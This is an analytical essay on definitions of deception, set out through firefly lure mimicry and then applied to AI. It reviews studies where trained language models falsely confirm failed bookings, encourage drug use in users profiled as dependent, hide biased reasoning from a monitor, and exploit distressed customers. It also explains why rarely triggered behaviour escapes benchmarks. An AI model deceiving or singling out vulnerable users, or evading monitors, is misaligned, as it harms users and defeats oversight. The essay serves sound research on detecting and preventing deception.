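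A flash can therefore be honest on average, in Searcy and Nowicki's sense, even if it is usually false. This is possible because a male usually survives a lure and rarely gets a chance to mate.

The deception would not be possible if every answer were a lure, because no value of *V* would then make approaching worthwhile, and selection would favour males that ignored the flash. Skyrms had argued, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception could be an equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis replied that the signals in his example only eliminate false states and so don't deceive. The *Photuris* lure is not a better example, because it works only if some *Photinus* females signal honestly.

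### Whose honesty sustains the lure

These models usually treat *Photuris* as a type of sender that gives *Photinus* males one kind of signal. But a real female may answer males of several prey species as well as males of her own species, so the definition of honesty matters.

A flash is true or false only as an answer to a particular male, within the code he uses. A *versicolor* female could give much the same pulse of light, after a similar delay, to a male of her own species and to a *macdermotti* male, but it would be false only as an answer to the *macdermotti* male.

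Lloyd's figure of 2 in 13 measures the reliability of the *Photinus* code across all the females answering in it, not the honesty of any one female. The code between *Photuris* females and their own males has a separate figure, and it could be highly reliable in the same meadow on the same night. An individual *Photuris* female therefore needs a separate description for each code she uses, because a male can't infer from her honesty in one code whether she is honest in another.

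The lure keeps working as long as the condition for approaching holds. That condition depends on the shares of answers that come from real mates and from predators, the risk of death, and the values of mating and survival. It does not depend on how *Photuris* females treat their own males. If they began to eat half of the *Photuris* males that came to mate, a *Photinus* male would face the same odds that evening. He would benefit only later, if there were fewer *Photuris* as a result.

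If *Photinus* females began answering after a different delay and their males came to respond only to the new delay, the old lure would stop working, however honest *Photuris* females were with their own males. The lure depends on *Photinus* females continuing to give the flash it imitates when they are ready to mate, not on any trust the *Photuris* female has earned.

Most human lying, by contrast, relies at least partly on the liar having told the same people the truth before. Skyrms and Barrett model that situation with an example based on capuchin monkeys. Low-ranking capuchins sometimes give a false alarm call near food, then take the food when a dominant monkey runs off. In the first stage of the model, one sender and one receiver learn an honest alarm by trial and error. In the second, the sender also learns to distinguish a safe chance to steal from every other situation, and it can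 give the alarm when no predator is near.

In simulations of a million rounds, the sender typically learned to lie when it had a safe chance and rarely lied otherwise. Predators were present in half of the rounds and safe chances to lie came up in a quarter, so about two in three alarms were still true. The receiver kept fleeing, and it chose the right act in just under three-quarters of the rounds. But if chances to lie came up in much more than a quarter of the rounds, the lies eventually made the alarm meaningless.

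In that model, a sender that lies too often ruins its own signal. A *Photuris* female, however, can answer every *Photinus* male she sees with a lure without damaging the code she uses to mate. If she succeeds too often, males of that prey species become harder to attract, which hurts both her hunting and the honest *Photinus* females. El-Hani and colleagues report that *macdermotti* males land some distance from an answering light and walk toward it slowly, signalling at longer and irregular intervals. They interpret this as an evolved response to *Photuris*. If so, *Photuris* mimicry makes *macdermotti* females that are ready to mate wait longer for a male.

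Switching between prey species may reduce this damage. Artiga and Paternotte note that mimics of this kind typically gain less as they become more common relative to the animals they copy. Suppose the females of two prey species each give 20 honest answers a night, and the local *Photuris* females give 60 lures. If all 60 go to one species, its males face three lures for every honest answer. If the lures are divided equally, males of both species face one and a half. At a 10 per cent death rate, the value a mating must exceed for responding to be worthwhile falls from 0.30 *D* to 0.15 *D*. More males should keep responding, even though the predators give just as many lures.

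The exception would be a mated *Photuris* female that lures and eats males of her own species. She would be using the code she once used honestly, and the unmated females of her species would keep it reliable.

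## 2018 to 2026: deception as what a signal was selected or trained to do

Skyrms, and Fallis and Lewis, judged the lure by its effect on the male who sees it, but we can also judge the lure by its history. *Photuris* females answer *Photinus* males today because earlier females that did so caught food and left more offspring. Many philosophers say that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so only pumping is its function.

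Artiga and Paternotte (2018), in *Deception: a functional account*, call a state deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state in another organism, or to keep information from it, and if it succeeds on this occasion. They write "state" rather than "signal" so that the definition also covers camouflage. The function of the *Photuris* female's answering flash is to make a *Photinus* male represent a female of his own species as present.

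Artiga and Paternotte's definition differs from Searcy and Nowicki's in two firefly cases, one of which is the male that escapes. The female has not deceived him on a strict reading of Searcy and Nowicki, but for Artiga and Paternotte she has deceived him once her flash has misinformed him, whether or not she eats him.

The other case is the first female to catch a *Photinus* male. If Lloyd's guess about the origin of the lure is right, she gave the answer she normally gave her mates, and a male of the wrong species came. She benefited and he was misled, so Searcy and Nowicki's definition counts this as deception. But selection had not yet favoured any answer for misleading *Photinus*, so for Artiga and Paternotte this was a lucky accident. Similarly, if a sudden mutation made part of a population misuse a signal, they would call it a collective error.

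How much history a trait needs to have a function is disputed. Artiga and Paternotte adopt Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" view, on which a trait's function depends on what has maintained it recently. They use it to answer the possible objection that, because prey evolve defences, no deceptive trait stays the same long enough to acquire a function. On this view, feathers can have the function of flight even if they first kept animals warm.

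### Why benefit and harm drop out

Artiga and Paternotte distinguish deception from error by function rather than benefit. A capuchin that gives an alarm because it mistakenly thinks a predator is near misinforms its neighbours, but misinforming is not the function of such calls, which persist because they are accurate often enough.

They then argue that requiring deception to benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived excludes real cases. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp held Nikkie back, it deceived him, although nobody knows whether he lost anything by leaving Yeroen alone. Deceivers can also lose by deceiving, as in experiments by Erat and Gneezy where some people told a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else considerably.

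Artiga and Paternotte found no real non-human case in which the deceiver loses, so they invented some. In one, a monkey spots a predator that the others would miss and gives the alarm call for a different predator. The group flees in a way suited to the wrong predator, but this is still better than staying. Calling makes the monkey conspicuous, but the habit could spread if it saves enough of the caller's relatives.

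The example shows that deception need not benefit the deceiver directly, but selection still requires some benefit, in this case to relatives that share the caller's genes. Benefit is therefore no longer part of the definition, but it still helps explain how the trait spread. This change matters little for *Photuris*, since a successful female eats the male, but it matters more for AI systems, where it is unclear what would count as a benefit.

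Artiga and Paternotte deliberately leave open what misinformation is, so their definition does not settle the dispute about males that expect mimics. Fallis and Lewis first argued that the lure does not misinform such a male. If they are right, the lure has the function of deceiving him but does not deceive him.

### The flash, the timing mechanism and the switch

A *Photuris* female's flash has several functions. She uses it to court, to lure prey and apparently to see the ground before take-off. Her answer to a prey male is the clearest candidate for a flash with a deceptive function. If it is strict mimicry, selection matched the delay before her answer to that of females of his species, because the males take a flash at that moment for a mate's. The meal, the poison and the protected eggs come later, but she gets them only because the male is misinformed.

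Entrainment is harder to classify. If a female's flashes synchronize with any rhythm, selection may never have shaped her response to the males she catches. If the ability evolved for courtship and *Photinus* males come only because it happens to produce a delay they accept, catching them would be a side effect, just as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping blood.

But on the modern-history view, luring can be a function of the ability however the ability originated. If females that followed prey rhythms ate more and left more offspring, and this helped keep the ability in the population, luring is now one of its functions. A general mechanism can have the function of deceiving without a separate history of selection for each victim species. A cuttlefish can match a seabed unlike any its ancestors rested on, and the match still has the function of hiding it. Similarly, a female that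 entrains to a species new to her lineage would be deceiving its males.

Whether entrainment has this function in *versicolor* is an empirical question. Vencl and colleagues found that females answered other species' patterns more often after mating, which suggests that selection has adapted the use of the mechanism to hunting, but does not show that it has changed the mechanism itself. A comparison within the genus would help, because Lloyd doubted that adults in one of its two main groups hunt. If females in that group follow arbitrary rhythms as readily as females of hunting species, the ability probably did not evolve for luring, but if the hunting species do it better, selection for luring has probably improved it.

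It seems better to call the female's answering flash deceptive and to say that the mating-induced switch controls when she gives it. The switch emits no light and males never perceive it, so it misleads them only by making those flashes more likely. Selection may have favoured it because it keeps virgins courting instead of hunting, or because it starts the hunting when a female has eggs to protect. Read literally, the 2018 definition might still count the switch as deceptive, since misinforming males is part of what made it beneficial. But the same reasoning would count her eyes as deceptive, because she could not answer males without them.

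### From fitness to reward

When Kenton and colleagues adapted Searcy and Nowicki's definition to AI, they replaced fitness with the training objective, which is either a loss that training lowers or a reward that it raises. A person's response benefits the system if it lowers the loss or raises the reward. An untrue statement that brings no such benefit is an error.

Kenton and colleagues saw a practical advantage in using the training objective to define what benefits a system. Biologists have to infer fitness, whereas developers choose the objective and can measure it. Developers can't remove every error, but they might remove deception by changing what benefits the system. Kenton and colleagues also suggested an alternative measure, the goal that a system appears to pursue in situations unlike its training. This loses some of the advantage because developers have to infer the goal from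 behaviour.

Their main measure depends on the past more than it first appears to. Once training is over, there may be no reward for a chatbot's answer to a particular user. A false answer then benefits the system only in the sense that similar answers benefited it during training. The definition is therefore close to one based on selected function.

The benefit must also come from the receiver's response. This matters for the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, repeating the claim lowers the loss whether or not any reader believes it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is an error rather than deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) counts such imitation as deception because it defines deception as systematically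 causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than truth, and treats imitating text as such an outcome.

"Error" seems the better description, because no one's false belief helps explain why the model learned to make the claim. The broader definition is reasonable for Park and colleagues, who want to warn policymakers about false beliefs whatever their cause.

### Points in a game

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), Taylor and Bergen went back to Mitchell's definition and measured benefit by the goal set in the prompt. They gave 18 language models simple two-player games. In the main condition, one player's gain was the other's loss. The model chose option A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who would choose last. The instructions did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen recorded a misrepresentation if the model chose A and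 announced B, and they called it deception if it could earn the model points.

Taylor and Bergen ran each condition 144 times per model. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often in the competitive game than in a version where every payoff was zero. They report that the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in four models after a correction for multiple comparisons. Eleven models misrepresented their choice more often when their message could still affect the other player's choice than when the other player had already chosen.

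The change in turn order is good evidence that many of the false messages depended on whether they could be useful. It is less clear that they would mislead anyone, because even at the highest rates only about 50 per cent of messages were false, and a player who knew this would learn nothing from them. Taylor and Bergen avoid this problem by asking how a credulous player would respond.

Training had probably not selected these particular lies, either. They more likely came from a general ability to follow instructions and work out what scores points, which raises the same problem as entrainment. Misleading receivers is one of that ability's functions if training strengthened it partly because it misled them, but only a side effect if training strengthened it solely on tasks such as mathematics.

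A second survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also uses a functional definition. The signal must lead the receiver to a belief, the receiver must act rationally on it, and the action must actually or potentially benefit the sender. The receiver's belief may be true, but it must differ from the sender's. Because the definition requires the sender to have beliefs, though not intentions, it would be hard to apply to a firefly.

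The survey is more helpful on telling deception from hallucination, such as a made-up citation. Chen and colleagues look for three signs of deception: the false output becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar contexts, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. These signs are good evidence of a selected function, and the first two could be checked in fireflies without assuming that fireflies have beliefs.

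### The case for intent

Researchers have not settled on one definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 per cent of which gave no formal definition.

The main rival to the functional approach still requires intention. Ward and colleagues argued in 2023 that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not itself hold. This definition excludes honest mistakes without appealing to fitness or reward, but it requires a way to attribute intentions to a machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its action. On this account, an agent also intends outcomes that it seeks only as a means to something else, and a victim's false belief is usually such a means.

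One way to look for an agent's reason for acting is to ask whether it would act differently if the outcome were already guaranteed. A firefly can pass a simple version of this test. A *Photuris lugubris* female usually turns off her lantern before attacking a male within reach, when she no longer needs to attract him. Her flashing therefore depends on where he is, but she doesn't need to represent what he believes to behave this way. A convincing test of intent would have to vary the receiver's beliefs while keeping everything else the same.

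Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that detectors should target strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They accept that simpler deception can do harm; for example, a chatbot's flattery may strengthen vulnerable users' delusions. But developers can measure flattery in the model's behaviour and train against it. A strategic deceiver that knows about the measurement might behave well only while it is being measured, so a detector would be most useful against strategic deception.

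They also warn that a detector could recognise simple deception and miss the strategic kind, or the reverse, because the two may have little in common inside a model. Researchers who test a detector on a mixture of the two could easily misjudge how well it detects each kind.

### Where the firefly stands on Mitchell's levels

Smith and colleagues sort their cases by adapting Mitchell's four levels.

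| Mitchell's level | What produces the deception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The body's appearance, which the animal cannot turn off | A stick insect |
| 2 | An innate response to circumstances | An opossum playing dead |
| 3 | A response the individual has learned | A dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden |
| 4 | An expectation about the other's state of mind | A poker player's bluff |

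A *Photuris* female belongs on the second level. She is above the stick insect because she can stay dark, and she answers only some flash patterns. The experimental results can be explained without assuming that she learned the lure. Adjusting her answer when a male turns away would put her on the third level only if she had learned to do so from what worked before.

Smith and colleagues merge the second and third levels for AI because a model has no clear division between innate and learned behavior. Their example of the merged level is a model trained to give wrong answers when the user is named Alice. The model probably carries out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. The firefly would also belong at this level, so a detector built only for strategic deception could miss the AI equivalent of a *Photuris* female.

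It is often hard to tell which level a model is on. Smith and colleagues discuss one that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or simply acquired a habit of criticising some nationalities.

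The case is clearer when judged by selected function. Training favoured the critical language partly because it got past the monitor, so keeping the monitor uninformed is one of its functions, whichever explanation is right. Artiga and Paternotte would count this as deception because their definition includes withholding information. Intent still matters because a developer can't tell from this function whether the model would find a new way to hide its reasons if the monitor improved.

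Intent also matters when a deception has no history of being selected for. An AI system might mislead its developers in a way that training never rewarded, because it has worked out that doing so would help it. Selection for misinforming people would not explain that act, but Artiga and Paternotte can still count it as deception because they allow functions to come from intentions as well as from selection. A screwdriver has the function of turning screws because someone designed it for that, and a human lie has the function its speaker intends. But applying this to an AI system requires establishing that it has intentions, which Kenton and colleagues wanted to avoid.

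### Does training select?

All this assumes that training can give outputs functions in roughly the way natural selection does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls training a form of artificial selection and says that a configuration of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that models learn something in training but find it less clear that the models undergo the right kind of selection.

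Unlike natural selection, training usually adjusts a single model, with no population of rivals that reproduce or die. This difference may not matter much if learning from feedback can also determine what counts as success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, which allows this. On that account, an outcome counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produces them. For example, if a dog learns within its lifetime to whine at the door because whining gets it let out, being let out counts as a success.

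Whether training can favour deception depends on what the feedback responds to. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses Patrick Butlin's doubt that a model trained only to predict words has any function involving the world outside the text. Readers' beliefs don't affect the loss at that stage, so training cannot favour an output because it misinforms them. That may change when people rate the model's outputs and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.

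This later training works much like the rule Skyrms used, in which a signal that scores above average becomes more common. Suppose that raters score honest answers 0.6 and misleading ones 0.8, and that one answer in ten is misleading at first. If each round multiplies the share of each kind by its score and rescales the shares to total 1, the odds of a misleading answer grow by a third per round. After eight rounds, more than half of the answers are misleading.

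This alone does not give the misleading answers the function of misleading, because raters may have liked them for another reason. If raters who knew the facts would have scored them at only 0.3, then the answers spread because they misinformed the raters, and misinforming is their function. If informed raters would still have given 0.8, perhaps because the answers were clearly written, the misinformation is a by-product. Developers could run this comparison directly, but no one can run an equivalent one on the ancestors of *Photuris*.

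Real training is messier, because the same weights affect many answers. It could therefore strengthen a misleading habit that shares weights with a useful one, much as a gene can spread a harmful trait along with a helpful one. The people whose reactions shaped the model may also differ from its later users. Still, training seems enough like selection to call a falsehood deceptive when the reward depends on someone's being misled, as it could in the 2024 experiments with simulated users. The resemblance is too weak to count every falsehood from a trained model as deception.

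### Whose benefit

The definitions disagree about what a falsehood has to promote.

| Source | What the falsehood has to promote |
|---|---|
| Searcy and Nowicki | The animal's fitness |
| Kenton and colleagues | The training objective, or the goal the system appears to pursue |
| Taylor and Bergen | The goal set in the prompt |
| Chen and colleagues | An actual or potential gain for the system |
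| Park and colleagues | Some outcome other than truth |
| Artiga and Paternotte | No particular party's interests |

It is odd to call a reward the model's own benefit. Smith and colleagues compare lowering the training loss to maximising genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. The comparison suggests that reward, like fitness, can explain why a behaviour persists, even if reward is not the model's goal. A *Photuris* female also gets a meal, which feeds her regardless of its effect on her fitness. These definitions don't show that a high reward is good for a model in that way.

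The developer's benefit is easier to identify, but deception often works against it. A company may profit when a flattering chatbot keeps its customers, but it may also lose when its system lies. Meta built Cicero to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances, and meant it to be largely honest. After an infrastructure failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero's position in the game by increasing the player's trust, but it did not support Meta's claim to have built an honest player.

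Artiga and Paternotte's account, which does not require deception to benefit the model or its developer, fits AI best. If training favoured an output because it misinformed people, the output can be deceptive even if the model has no interests and the developer loses money. The remedy that Kenton and colleagues proposed still applies, since changing the rewards used in training can change the model's behaviour whether or not those rewards are good for the model.

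## 2024 to 2026: language models that treat a few users differently

Companies that run chatbots can train them on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are free, whereas developers usually pay people to judge a model's answers. But some users approve of answers that are false or bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, called such users gameable and examined what a model learns from them. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of users were gameable, and the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

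### Training on simulated approval

For their chatbot, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Copies of the same model, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting, rated the chatbot's replies as a user might. In a typical round, the chatbot had 160 conversations. The researchers treated the ten highest-rated conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as if they had received a thumbs-down. An algorithm then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top ten and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom ten, and the adjusted chatbot began the next round.

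The team built four settings and at first made every user gameable.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a habit such as gambling or drug use and wants approval | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
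| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A user's question hints at a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Before training, the model had rarely behaved badly outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics.

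### Two per cent of users

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with others who gave better ratings to sound advice. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

In one published example, from a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days wrote that he was exhausted and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week. The model received the same message with two different profiles of him. It told him to take the drug when the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but challenged his belief that he needed it when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

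The team asked this model to write down its reasons before replying. For the dependent version of the man, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. This looks like intent, but Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also used an extreme prompt that repeatedly pressed the model for its deepest motive. In most examples, the model justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

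GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful the replies were. On milder subjects such as overspending, it rated encouragement as harmful only when its input also showed that the user was gullible, so some of the measured difference between the two groups may come from the judge. This can't explain the methamphetamine example, where the advice itself changed.

The 2 per cent result applies only to the therapy setting. In the booking setting, every user was gameable because none could see the failed tool call, so the paper does not show a model lying about bookings to only 2 per cent of users.

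The booking lies are the clearer case of deception. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so a false confirmation was rewarded because it misinformed them. In the therapy setting, some gameable users might have rewarded encouragement even if they had known how dangerous it was, which would make it closer to flattery. But some therapy replies were also misleading, as when the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicines from work to sell was only borrowing. The therapy experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can single out a few users, but the booking experiment is better evidence that training can favour a falsehood because it misinforms.

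### What the model needs to see

To single out gameable users, a model needs some sign of who they are. Williams and colleagues worried that the word "gullible" made them too easy to identify, so they tried other signs in a population where half the users were gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than when their profiles called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that that description may have made the model more careful at first.

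Another version had no profiles, and the messages barely differed between groups. The model had difficulty telling the users apart after one message but not after two. When even the opening messages were identical, it could distinguish users only by the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

A model that can't tell users apart may become more indulgent with everyone. To test this, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent, then gave the trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

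Before training, the model told about 34 per cent of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same, but every ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points. The model also cleared more of the blameless posters. In signal-detection terms, its criterion (the threshold for approving) fell, while its discrimination (the ability to distinguish between the two groups) held steady.

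When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the result looked much more like the therapy experiment. The model cleared at least 96 per cent of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, but among other posters who were at fault, it cleared fewer than it had before training. The same kind of reward can therefore make a model more lenient with users in general or only with some of them, depending on what information it has about each user. Similarly, a *Photuris* female could not match her answer to a male's species if all males flashed alike.

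It is unclear whether an arbitrary sign is enough for a model to learn which users to target. Williams and colleagues found targeting based on users' favourite colours, but Zhang and colleagues found none when they gave each type of user a meaningless tag. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues tried the tags in only one training run, where the model settled into a different way of earning reward, and the two teams used different models and training methods.

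### Other models

Williams and colleagues repeated their training with three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in all three. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to one small Llama model, but these results don't establish how a model's size affects which users it targets.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and it suggests that larger models can be either more or less harmful. The study adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable, and the main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated them than the other users.

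In therapy, larger models had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. In advice and politics, larger models had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of this reversal by changing the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist helped, but the correlation approached the one in therapy only when the team also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an open warning about a user, but also to be better at noticing when a user's tone suggests a wish for approval. This fits Taylor and Bergen's finding that models that scored better on reasoning misrepresented more in their games.

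The protection in therapy came from safety training rather than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without such training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The training method probably mattered too. Williams and colleagues picked the best ten conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful reply could enter training if a user loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same user, so training could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model produced one among those five.

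The 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-Chat model showed no increase in harmful exploitation during the first half of training. Exploitation then rose sharply and ended up worse than in the smaller models in its family. A developer who checked the model only halfway through training would have missed the increase.

### What benchmarks and repairs missed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference in its scores.

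We should expect this if the bad behaviour depends on a cue that the tests don't contain. One of the sycophancy tests consists of quiz questions, some with a remark about what the user thinks the answer is. Nothing in it would trigger a model that misbehaves when a profile describes someone as dependent. A benchmark can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues' models became more indulgent with everyone, but their scores on a standard sycophancy test barely changed because it didn't measure whether the model clears people who are at fault. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, most of seven safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would exploit gameable users. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted exploitation well in the advice setting.

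Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce harm, but it improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer might have thought it had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in therapy and politics the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In booking, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The team had explicitly told the filter to count hiding an error from the user as deception, but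 it still had trouble recognising this subtler form.

### Would real people reward this?

No real person rated a conversation in any of these training experiments. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users who did something harmful had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but argue that it matters less than it seems, because only a small minority of real users would have to give such ratings for a model to learn the behaviour. This is a reasonable argument that the behaviour could arise, but it gives little indication of how often it would. Eshuijs and colleagues raise a further doubt, since they found that the model that rated conversations often disagreed with a second model.

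Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to convince the raters that wrong answers were right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people change their beliefs or choices, which tests with simulated users can't establish. None of this work shows a model learning from real customers to mislead a small group of them.

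### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Suppose a share *p* of conversations contains the cue that sets off bad behaviour, and a tester draws conversations at random. The chance that *n* conversations all lack the cue is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the cue at least once, the tester must bring this chance down to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* conversations when *p* is small.

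| Share of conversations with the cue | Random tests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A trigger that appears in 2 per cent of conversations is not especially hard to encounter. One that appears in 1 in 10,000 is much harder to encounter, but a service with a million conversations a day would still have about a hundred that contain it.

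If the model misbehaves in only three-quarters of the conversations that contain the cue, the tester needs 199 conversations instead of 149. The tester must then recognise the bad replies. About three of 149 conversations will contain a 2 per cent cue. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary replies, it will also raise about three false alarms, and someone will have to work out which flags have something in common. An average score makes the problem even harder to see, because the overall rate of harmful replies rises by only two percentage points even if every reply to the cue is harmful.

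The calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. If a benchmark never includes the profiles of gameable users, adding more questions of the same kind won't show how the model treats those users. Williams and colleagues conclude that the developer may have to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

### Pairs that differ only in the user

Testers can do much better if they choose the cue themselves. They send the same question twice, changing only what it says about the user, and compare the replies. If a cue triggers a harmful reply three times in four, three such pairs have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one. Testers need several samples of each version because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

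In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined chatbots that businesses use to advise customers, where a hidden instruction may tell the chatbot to sell a particular option. Each customer message had two versions, identical except for one sentence in which the customer wrote either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. The study covered 540 everyday decisions and 15 models.

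The researchers first recorded which of two options each model preferred without any instruction, then told it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The chatbot recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no instruction. When told to promote the voucher, it suggested the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

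A model may mention money more often to anyone who brings it up, so simply comparing replies to the two messages would mislead. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the hidden instruction increased the model's use of the customer's situation as a sales argument, then subtracted the increase for the partner message. Across the nine open-source models, the instruction increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for financial strain than for its opposite, and by 6.7 points more for distress than for its opposite. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain. GPT-6.1-sol followed the hidden instruction in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

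The business gave these models a goal, and the models found arguments that suited each person. They had not learned from gameable users to look for weak customers, so training on ratings is not the only way to get a model that treats people differently.

Testing a model with paired prompts resembles Lloyd's method of changing a flashlight's pattern and watching whether the same *Photuris* female changed her answer. Both methods hold the sender constant and vary what it receives. A model is easier to test in one respect, because a tester can start every conversation from exactly the same state, whereas a female has already seen the first pattern when she sees the second. However, Lloyd could learn which patterns to try from the males flying in the meadow, while nobody can list everything about a user that might matter to a model. A tester with 1,000 suspected cues would need about 3,000 pairs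 to try each one three times, and the list might still omit the cue that matters, such as the user's favourite colour.

### Error, refusal and ordinary tailoring

A model can give two users different replies without deceiving either. A good adviser uses simpler words with a beginner, and may rightly recommend a refund to someone short of money and a voucher to someone who travels every week. This tailoring helps each person reach a true belief or a suitable choice.

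Language models can also make more mistakes with some users than with others, or refuse them more often. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, all since replaced by newer models, and put a short biography of the user before each question. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little education than when there was no biography. They also did worse when it described a non-native English speaker.

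The researchers recorded wrong answers and refusals separately. Claude Opus refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated users from abroad, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no biography. It refused questions from some less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power, anatomy and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some refusals described the question as outside the user's experience, although the model answered the same question correctly for other users.

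Being less truthful or less helpful with some users does not by itself make these models deceptive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models had learned prejudices from their training data, or that poorly informed raters had rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistakes. Only the second explanation would give the wrong answers a misleading function, and the experiment does not test it. A refusal usually doesn't give the user a false belief about the subject. Under the definition that Kenton and colleagues adapted, a refusal could still be deceptive, but only if the system had benefited from the user's ignorance.

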